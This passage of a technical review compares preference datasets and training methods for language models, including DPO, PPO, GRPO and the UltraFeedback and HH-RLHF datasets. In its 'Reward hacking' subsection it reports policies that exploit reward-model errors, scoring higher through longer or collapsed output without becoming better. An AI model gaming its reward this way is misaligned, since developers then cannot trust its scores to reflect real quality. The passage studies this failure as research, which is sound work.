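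The Self-Contrast method of Liu, Song and colleagues also uses the stored response as chosen, but selects the rejected ones more carefully. The SFT model writes 32 responses to a prompt. A separate model measures how similar each is in meaning to the stored response, and the method discards the most similar three-quarters in case they are just as good. The remaining eight can all serve as rejected responses. On MT-Bench, a chat test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 5.90. It reached 6.64 after DPO on 16,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 6.75 with one Self-Contrast pair for each of 16,000 UltraChat prompts, and 6.88 with eight pairs per prompt. On the average of six academic benchmarks, the UltraFeedback model scored slightly higher, at 59.7 against 59.2 for the eight-pair version. These scores do not isolate the value of real preference judgments, because the datasets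 differ in their prompts as well as their labels, and the eight-pair version contains eight times as many pairs.

Both methods label ChatGPT's response as the better one by assumption, without comparing it to the model's own. This assumption is plausible for a weak model but becomes less so as the model improves. Because the chosen response always comes from ChatGPT and the rejected one from the model, the policy can also increase the margin by imitating ChatGPT's style, whether or not that style makes a response better.

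### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, including questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and traditional language-processing tasks. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad responses. They also varied the instructions given to the models, for example telling them to put honesty first. This produced 255,864 responses.

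GPT-4 then judged the responses in two ways. In one, it saw all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following written criteria and giving reasons. In the other, it saw each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of datasets and tested them on human comparisons from WebGPT, a dataset of answers based on web searches. Accuracy was 65.2% with the average of the four aspect scores and 62.0% with the overall score. They suggest that separate aspects are easier to judge, and that seeing the responses side by side keeps GPT-4's scoring consistent.

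UltraFeedback in its original form thus contains scores, and somebody has to turn them into pairs. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists an example in which the user asks the model to answer questions as if it were Shrek. Vicuna-33B cheerfully agreed and scored 5, while Bard replied with the single word "Ogre" and scored 1. Suppose the other two responses scored 4 and 3. There are then several ways to proceed:

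- Comparing every response with every other gives six pairs. Cui and colleagues got 340,025 pairs from the full dataset for their reward model.
- Taking the best and the worst gives one easy pair, 5 against 1.
- Taking the best and a random other response gives 5 against 4, 3 or 1, with equal chances. Tunstall and colleagues chose this rule for Zephyr because it makes the pairs more varied and the task harder.

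*Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several scores to one verdict requires choosing between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. Safety is not one of the four aspects scored in UltraFeedback, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations, so the dataset offers little guidance on when to refuse.

To test GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. Ties were allowed, so random agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as one more student. It agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF, where judges had only two options. A consistent judge can still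 be biased, and Cui and colleagues warn that language models may favor longer responses, certain styles or certain positions in a list.

UltraFeedback also contains simple scoring errors. Argilla, a maker of data-labeling software, sorted the chosen responses by overall score and found that some with the highest score, 10, had extremely negative critiques. The same mismatch appeared in the pairs released for Zephyr, although the Zephyr paper describes selecting responses by their mean score. Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and then put the total at about 2,000, or around 3% of the prompts. That share is small, but a rule that picks the highest-scoring response will nearly always select a bad response with a false 10.

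Argilla later released a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and counted 60,908 pairs. The cleaned version also leaves out the prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The original UltraFeedback includes all the TruthfulQA questions, so a model trained on it has been trained on the test questions. Cui and colleagues removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three other chat tests, and advised users to check for overlap with any further benchmarks.

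### What each dataset settles in advance

| | HH-RLHF | UltraChat | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in training | Preference pairs | SFT | Preference pairs, made from scores |
| Size | About 170,000 comparisons | 1.47 million dialogues, or about 200,000 after filtering | About 64,000 prompts with four responses each |
| Source of prompts | Crowdworkers | ChatGPT | Six existing datasets |
| Source of responses | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models | ChatGPT | 17 models |
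| Source of labels | Crowdworkers | None | GPT-4 |
| Known defects | Low agreement, conflicting goals | Stilted or unhelpful phrasing before filtering | False top scores, benchmark questions among the prompts |
| Form of dialogue | Several turns | Several turns | One turn |

For most users, the responses in both preference datasets are off-policy from the first training step. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models, which makes it more likely that some resemble what a new policy would write. But those models don't include Mistral 7B, the basis of Zephyr, or any model released since 2023. As models improve, a growing share of the chosen responses will be worse than what the policy can already produce.

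### Fourteen datasets compared

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each of 14 preference datasets. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, one with pairs based on the overall score and one with pairs based on the average of the aspect scores. They used Zephyr's hyperparameters, which had worked well across datasets in pilot runs, and evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

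| Training data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

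HH-RLHF raised the average by 1.3 points, and UltraFeedback with aspect scores raised it by 4.2. Without the truthfulness category, the average would have fallen slightly with HH-RLHF but still risen by 2.5 points with UltraFeedback.

Size does not explain the difference. HH-RLHF had 158,530 pairs in this experiment, and cutting it to 60,908, the size of UltraFeedback, lowered its average only to 57.8. HelpSteer, a human-labeled dataset with 9,270 pairs, reached 58.0. Its pairs, like those in the better version of UltraFeedback, come from separate scores for several aspects of a response.

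DPO on some datasets made the model worse. Training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered the average score to 54.7 with the 2023 version and 51.5 with the 2024 version, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1, respectively. Ivison and colleagues infer that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. With hyperparameters held constant, the average varied by 9.5 points across datasets.

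Synthetic datasets generally did better than human ones, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 is the better judge, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. The closest to a direct comparison comes from AlpacaFarm, which released preferences from both people and GPT-4. The human set averaged 56.2 and the GPT-4 set, which was twice as large, averaged 56.9. GPT-4 is also the usual judge in AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the three instruction-following tests, so models trained on GPT-4's preferences may score higher on those tests because GPT-4 also grades them. This cannot explain UltraFeedback's gain of 3.1 points in reasoning, where the tests have fixed answers.

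### Which properties of a pair matter

Subsets of UltraFeedback allow a cleaner test because the judge stays the same. Ivison and colleagues sorted the 17 models into strong, middling and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each group's responses. After DPO, the average scores were 57.3 for the strong group, 58.1 for the middling group and 57.5 for the weak group. They conclude that accurate judgments matter more than the quality of the responses. The source of the prompts made somewhat more difference, with averages from 56.7 to 58.9, although these subsets differed in size.

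Later studies give response quality a larger role. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes from both theory and experiments that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response and less on that of the rejected one. It argues that a larger difference between the two helps largely because the chosen response is then usually better. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. The high-scoring pairs performed 9.35 points better overall.

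The control for score gaps may explain much of the disagreement. In the strong group of Ivison and colleagues, the models' average scores ranged only from 4.12 to 4.50, so many pairs must have been close to ties. In the weak group they ranged from 2.57 to 3.44, which leaves clearer winners. The strong group's better responses and the weak group's clearer winners could have canceled each other out. The benchmarks also differ. *AIR* found its largest gains on chat and open-ended reasoning tests, whereas the average of Ivison and colleagues includes factual knowledge, which hardly changed with any dataset.

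The best size for the gap is less settled. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves a tighter bound on how fast DPO converges when training favors pairs that have a large reward gap and in which the policy also gives the higher-reward response a higher probability. But fast convergence does not guarantee a good final model, and an easy pair such as the two Shrek responses shows little about what separates a good answer from an excellent one. Moderate gaps worked better in the experiments in *AIR*.

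*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response had a reward score at least as high as the chosen one's. Some of these pairs will reflect scoring errors or differences of taste rather than wrong labels, but they are worth checking before training.

Good scores can still yield poor preference pairs, depending on the rule used to rank responses. In an experiment on a specialized task, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) changed only this rule and kept the base model, scoring model, pool of responses and number of pairs (4,000) the same. The policy trained on pairs from a rule with a hard pass-or-fail condition hit the target in 31% of single attempts, compared with 13% for a rule that added up the component scores. Two studies that report DPO "on UltraFeedback" may also have used different rules to turn its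 scores into pairs, so a difference between their results may have nothing to do with β or the learning rate.

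## Why is RLHF with PPO hard to stabilize and tune?

Once the reward model is trained, RLHF usually optimizes the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO as using more computing resources in exchange for stability. PPO still has a reputation for instability, partly because its updates rely on estimates from two other models, either of which can be wrong.

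### One PPO step

A step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each one, and the reward model gives every finished response a single score. PPO treats each token as a separate action, so it also needs a reward for each token. In the formulation of Ivison and colleagues, every token receives the KL penalty

−β · log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose a response has four tokens and a score of 2, with β = 0.05.

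| Token | Log ratio to the reference model | Reward | Return | Value estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.91 | 2.2 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

The return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The value estimate comes from a value model, or critic, which predicts the return before the policy writes the token. The advantage is the return minus this prediction. For the third token, the value model predicted a return of 2.2 but the actual return was only 1.91, so PPO will make that token less likely in that position.

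In practice, PPO blends this calculation with a one-token estimate, which replaces the later rewards with the next value estimate. For the second token, the one-token estimate is 0.01 + 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.71 instead of 0.42. A setting called λ controls the blend. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that full returns (λ = 1) are noisy, while one-token estimates (λ = 0) depend heavily on the accuracy of the value model.

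The policy update then maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 10% brings no further gain once its probability passes 12%. A token with a negative advantage stops mattering below 8%. Because ρ equals 1 at the first update, clipping has an effect only when PPO makes several updates on the same batch. The value model learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions. The policy then writes new responses, and the next step begins.

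### Models, settings and cost

PPO normally uses four models. It trains the policy and value models and keeps the reward and reference models frozen. DPO trains one model and needs at most one frozen model. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because training also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages for every parameter. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used machines with eight H100 GPUs but still had to move the reference and reward models to the CPU for their 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

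Ivison and colleagues give training times for a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. PPO took three days on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 chips, after roughly 10 hours of reward-model training. DPO took 9 hours, even though it made three passes through the data and PPO made one. RLHF thus took about nine times as long. The ratio of total computation could be twice as high, because some of their runs used pods half that size and the paper does not give the size for DPO.

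Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time, so the extra models explain little of the slowdown. When Ivison and colleagues generated 512 responses at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

DPO's main settings are the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and β. PPO has these as well, and it adds the clipping range, λ, the weight of the value model's loss, the sampling temperature and the maximum response length. The reward model needs its own learning rate and training length. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, got good results from PPO with settings quite different from those in the other two studies.

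| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a larger reward model | 0.1 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 64 | 512 |
| Use of each batch | Four passes | One pass | Split into four mini-batches |
| Passes through the prompts | About 8.6 | 1 | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code |
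| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

RLHF with PPO has many settings but does not necessarily require much tuning. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO at three model sizes, without any search. OpenAI had searched separately at each stage of the project they were reproducing.

### Noisy gradients and the missing normalizing term

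PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it estimates the direction of improvement from sampled responses. These estimates can be very noisy. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses to a prompt, with rewards of 9 and 8, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the better one. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each sampled response contributes its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one, so the estimate is either 4.5 or −4. The average, 0.25, has the correct sign, but a single estimate is far too large and has the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 8.5 from both rewards makes the estimate 0.25 for either response.

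Rafailov and colleagues use the derivation of DPO to explain why RLHF needs such a baseline. They write the quantity that RLHF maximizes, averaged over the policy's responses, as

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The normalizing term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so omitting it does not change the best policy, but it does change the noise in the updates. At the best policy, the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Subtracting both terms from the reward leaves zero for every response, so no sample changes the policy. Without the normalizing term, each sample still produces an update scaled by β log Z(x), and these updates cancel only on average.

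Calculating the normalizing term Z(x) takes too much computation, so RLHF has to estimate a baseline. A value model can provide one, but Rafailov and colleagues note that it can be hard to train. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. DPO needs no baseline because Z(x) cancels within each preference pair.

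The argument is theoretical, and the DPO paper does not measure the variance of PPO's gradients. The argument also applies fully only to policy gradients without a good baseline. An accurate value model removes much of this noise in PPO, so how much remains depends largely on how accurate the value model stays as the policy changes.

### When the value model falls behind

The value model has to predict the returns of a policy that changes at every update, and training can become unstable when it lags behind. This happened in a faster setup used by Ivison and colleagues, in which the policy generated 512 responses and was then updated eight times, on 64 responses each. They initially calculated all the log-probabilities and value estimates once, at the start of the batch, as most PPO implementations do. These were out of date by the later updates, and training became severely unstable. The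 value model's loss had not fallen fast enough to give reliable advantages. Recalculating the log-probabilities and value estimates before each update fixed the problem.

They also found that making several passes over each batch destabilized training, and that going through the prompts more than once sometimes made it collapse. Yet Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch and more than eight through the prompts, and most of their runs succeeded. Advice about these settings does not transfer reliably between codebases, models and tasks.

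Zheng and colleagues attributed early fluctuations to the policy having no consistent direction to follow while the value model is still learning. They recommend training the value model for a while before the first policy update. Whether the value model started as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model made little difference in the end.

### Reward hacking

A policy can raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better responses. This is called reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues found such errors in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, one response asked for more details and the other confidently called it a porridge. Human annotators had preferred the first response, but the reward model scored the second higher. A reward model trained on Chinese data favored longer answers with invented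 facts.

In one set of PPO runs without extra safeguards, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policies had collapsed. They wrote longer responses and had lower perplexity, meaning that they had become more certain of each next token. Response length, perplexity and KL divergence were better signs of the collapse than the reward. The reward model's accuracy was also an unreliable guide. The model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full epoch, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

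Huang and colleagues trained summarization policies with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimized badly, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 is 4.25 points of reward. Even after the penalty, these runs achieved a higher total reward than the others, so PPO had optimized the objective as specified. Yet some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, their summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time, while the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time.

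The small reward model is a likely cause. It matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. But the seed also mattered, since only two of the four runs failed in this way.

The KL penalty is the main means of stabilizing PPO. Anthropic used a weight of only 0.001 and saw little effect, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long training. The right weight also depends on the reward model. When Ivison and colleagues lowered the weight, β, from 0.05 towards 0.025, the average score fell sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but not with a 70-billion-parameter one. A better reward model may therefore make PPO easier to tune, but it requires running a larger model.

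There may also be no single best time to stop training. In a three-epoch run, the policy's score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, peaked after about half an epoch, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked after one. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, improved throughout. A team that tuned PPO on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have trained past the peaks on the other two tests.

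### Implementation details

Small programming choices can change the result of a PPO run. Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details from their reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. One is to turn off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time it is computed, so the ratio ρ differs from 1 before the policy has changed.

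The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a response. In one example, its output was 0.65 there and −1.83 two tokens earlier, so reading the score at the wrong position could make a good response look bad. If the policy never produces the marker, the score is undefined, and programmers must choose a substitute. Huang and colleagues use −1, while Ivison and colleagues use a large negative number such as −10. Many programs also use the same marker to pad short texts to a common length. SFT then ignores the marker as padding, so the model may never learn to stop.

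Even experienced teams disagree about such choices. Ivison and colleagues compared their code with four other open implementations on eight choices, including how to initialize the value model and whether to normalize rewards. The only choice all five shared was to rescale the advantages within each batch. Four of the five also rescale the rewards. Huang and colleagues found that rescaling rewards led to shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 judged worse, although the difference mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length.

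Zheng and colleagues tested many such choices and combined the most effective ones in a version called PPO-max. It normalizes and clips rewards, applies a KL penalty to each token, trains the value model in advance, and mixes in some ordinary pretraining. PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, which shows that careful engineering could already stabilize PPO at that scale in 2023. Although the work focused more on stability than final quality, human judges preferred the resulting English model to the SFT model by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts and by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts, with ties making up the rest.

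### How much the details matter for dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues measured how much three of these details contribute by starting from PPO with batches of 64 and adding one change at a time. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Larger batches average out more noise. A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty does not keep pulling the policy toward the original SFT model throughout training.

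For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in training. For code, they trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS figures are the share of problems the model solved within five attempts.

| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
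|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On HH-RLHF, basic PPO achieved 94% of the total gain over SFT, and all three changes together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. On introductory APPS problems, basic PPO cut the SFT model's pass rate by more than half. Advantage normalization brought the pass rate back to about the SFT level, and PPO beat SFT only after moving to larger batches.

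PPO's fragility therefore depends on the task. The reward for code was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, which leaves little to learn from when most programs fail. If a policy solves 5% of its attempts, a batch of 64 contains about three successes and a batch of 512 about 26. A reward model for dialogue instead gives every response a graded score. The code model was also nearly five times as large, its responses could be four times as long, and it trained for more epochs, all of which may have contributed. The table gives only one score per configuration, so the smallest differences between configurations may be noise.

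The choice of β showed the opposite pattern, affecting PPO more on dialogue than on code. On HH-RLHF, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629, which erased almost half the gain over SFT, while DPO's reward fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered PPO's average pass rate only from 15.1% to 14.9%. Someone who tuned PPO on dialogue would learn to set β carefully but might conclude that batch size hardly matters, which would be a serious mistake on code.

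### Online methods without a value model

Several newer methods keep the online training loop but drop the value model. The simplest use REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm that treats the whole response as one action and needs only a baseline, such as the average recent reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

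Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO gives them 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards were 2.01, 2, 2 and 1.99, RLOO's advantages would shrink a hundredfold, but GRPO's would stay the same because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO can therefore update the model as much for tiny, possibly meaningless differences as for large ones. When all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt under either method.

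Like the normalizing term described by Rafailov and colleagues, the group average removes what all responses to a prompt have in common. It needs no training and cannot lag behind the policy. Dropping the value model leaves only one model to train, as in DPO. On tasks with exact tests, such as coding, the reward model is unnecessary too.

Simpler alternatives to PPO weaken the contrast between simple DPO and complex RLHF, which dates from a time when RLHF usually meant PPO. Ivison and colleagues note that work such as *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) got good results from REINFORCE with some adjustments for language models. But these methods still have to generate responses, which took up nearly all of PPO's training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. These methods are also vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model.

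Removing the value model has not made online training reliably stable either. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Training was unstable, and the model's responses became less varied. Changes to clipping, prompt selection, loss averaging and the handling of overlong responses raised the score to 50. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes GRPO runs on very large models that collapsed and could not be recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings. The team attributes the collapses to noise from GRPO's token-by-token probability ratios, which builds up over long responses.

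Both reports concern long mathematical or coding solutions, so they provide little evidence about how GRPO would behave on short dialogues like those in HH-RLHF. Online training can also be unstable with the DPO loss, as Lanchantin and colleagues found when it suddenly diverged.

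## What did the first DPO experiments show?

The first evidence that DPO avoids PPO's difficulties comes from three experiments in the original 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Five months later, Zephyr applied DPO to a stronger model, and many others copied its settings.

| Experiment | Starting model | Source of preference labels | β for DPO | Comparison with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | Sentiment classifier | 0.05 to 5 | With learned and true rewards |
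| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion | People | 0.5 | With a learned reward |
| Dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion | People (HH-RLHF) | 0.1 | No working PPO model |
| Zephyr | Mistral, 7 billion | GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 0.1 | Only with another group's model |

### Movie reviews with a known reward

In the first experiment, the policy generated continuations of IMDb movie reviews from their first few words, with the goal of making them positive. A pretrained sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on ordinary reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to rank them. This produced six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

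Because the reward was known, Rafailov and colleagues could measure how well each method optimized the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Every policy has an average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model, and one method is better than another if its policies get more reward at the same divergence. The best combinations a method achieves form its reward-KL frontier. To trace these frontiers, they did 22 training runs across all the methods, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO and a target KL divergence of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO. They evaluated each policy every 100 steps until it converged.

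DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that used the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model. One version of these runs used a public library's default settings, and another used normalized rewards and further tuning.

The comparison with true rewards is the most informative part of the experiment because it rules out errors in a reward model as the cause of PPO's results. No policy can beat the frontier that exact optimization of the true reward would produce. If PPO does worse than DPO even with the true reward, it must have failed to find the best policy. That supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimize, although a better PPO setup might have closed the gap.

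The conditions also suited offline DPO unusually well. The SFT model had generated all the stored responses, so the data were on-policy at the start of training. The prompts were short, and each had six pairs. The classifier's labels were consistent, whereas the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy.

The sweep covers a hundredfold range of β, but the frontier does not measure sensitivity to β. Two policies on the frontier can behave very differently because one has barely moved from the reference model and the other has moved far from it, so someone training a chatbot still has to choose between them.

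### Summaries of forum posts

The second experiment used Reddit posts and human preferences between summaries of them. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. This is a practical advantage for DPO, but temperature is set when using a finished model, so the result is only weak evidence of how hard either method is to train.

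The four-point lead is small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used 256 samples in a similar evaluation. With that many comparisons per method, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates would be about four points.

A direct comparison by human judges provides stronger evidence. They preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error is about three points, or somewhat more because two people judged many of the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues put the same comparison to GPT-4 with two different prompts:

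- Asked simply which summary captured the important information better, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time.
- Asked to consider conciseness as well, it preferred DPO 54% of the time.

The wording of the prompt thus decided which method won. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the other prompt for their main summarization results. On this comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, and those judges agreed with one another 65% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a human judge, but a lead of a few points depended on details of the evaluation.

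The researchers also tested the trained policies on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO still did better than PPO on this unfamiliar text, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit prompts without preference labels.

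Rafailov and colleagues wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned β for summarization, so the results might underestimate DPO. Later evidence suggests they were right. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* added a penalty for long responses to the DPO loss and trained policies at several values of β. With the penalty, policies trained at β = 0.05 and β = 0.01 produced responses about as long as those trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 15% better on the Reddit summaries and close to 20% better on HH-RLHF. The penalty alone made no statistically significant difference to win rates, so most of the improvement probably came from the lower β.

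This finding supports DPO's quality but weakens the claim about tuning. The original summarization experiment used β = 0.5, and a user who kept that value would have gotten considerably worse results.

### Dialogue without a working PPO baseline

For the third experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used HH-RLHF and the substitute reference model they had made from Pythia-2.8B. They tested the policies on prompts with a single user message and used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the chosen response in the dataset.

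DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen responses. Neither fine-tuning on those responses alone nor prompting the original Pythia model with two example dialogues did so. According to the instructions Rafailov and colleagues published with their code, training on four A100 GPUs takes only about 1 hour 30 minutes for SFT and 2 hours 45 minutes for DPO.

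The experiment had no working PPO model for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public one built with trlX, an open-source library for RLHF, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the original Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 responses from the fine-tuned model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. DPO did as well or better. The researchers considered best-of-128 a rough proxy for PPO because both optimize the same reward and because of their summarization results.

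Best-of-128 sampling is a reasonable but limited proxy for the quality of PPO's outputs. Picking the best of N samples produces a policy whose KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.9 for N = 128. PPO can move further from the original model, which can make its outputs better or worse. Best-of-128 is no use as a proxy for PPO's stability or ease of tuning, because it involves no reinforcement learning and so cannot fail in the ways that PPO does.

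PPO could produce a working baseline on this kind of data. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) trained PPO policies with 160 million to 20 billion parameters on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Human judges preferred these policies to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time. That figure is not comparable with DPO's win rates, which are measured against the dataset's chosen responses, but it suggests that the public model's failure had more to do with that model than with PPO.

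The trlX project also supports some of the complaints about PPO. Havrilla and colleagues call reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle to hyperparameter choice". They needed large batches, and their policies heavily overfitted the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so they stopped training early. PPO also required more hardware than DPO. The HH-RLHF setup in trlX's *Examples* assumes eight A100 GPUs for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with one of them reserved for the reward model.

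Havrilla and colleagues also tested a different offline method, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which learns from stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each chosen one and −1 for each rejected one. Its policies also beat the SFT models at least 60% of the time, took a small fraction of PPO's computing power to train and were much less prone to overfitting the reward, but they fell short of PPO overall. Some of the convenience that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO may therefore come from training offline rather than from the DPO loss.

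The dialogue experiment contains the paper's only direct measurement of stability. Rafailov and colleagues tracked the win rate during training at different sampling temperatures. DPO reached its best performance fairly quickly, and its lead over the chosen responses then stayed roughly steady. This is evidence that performance did not decline rapidly, but only for one model on one dataset. They did not repeat the run with other random seeds and had no PPO training curve to compare it with.

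### The Zephyr recipe and its scores

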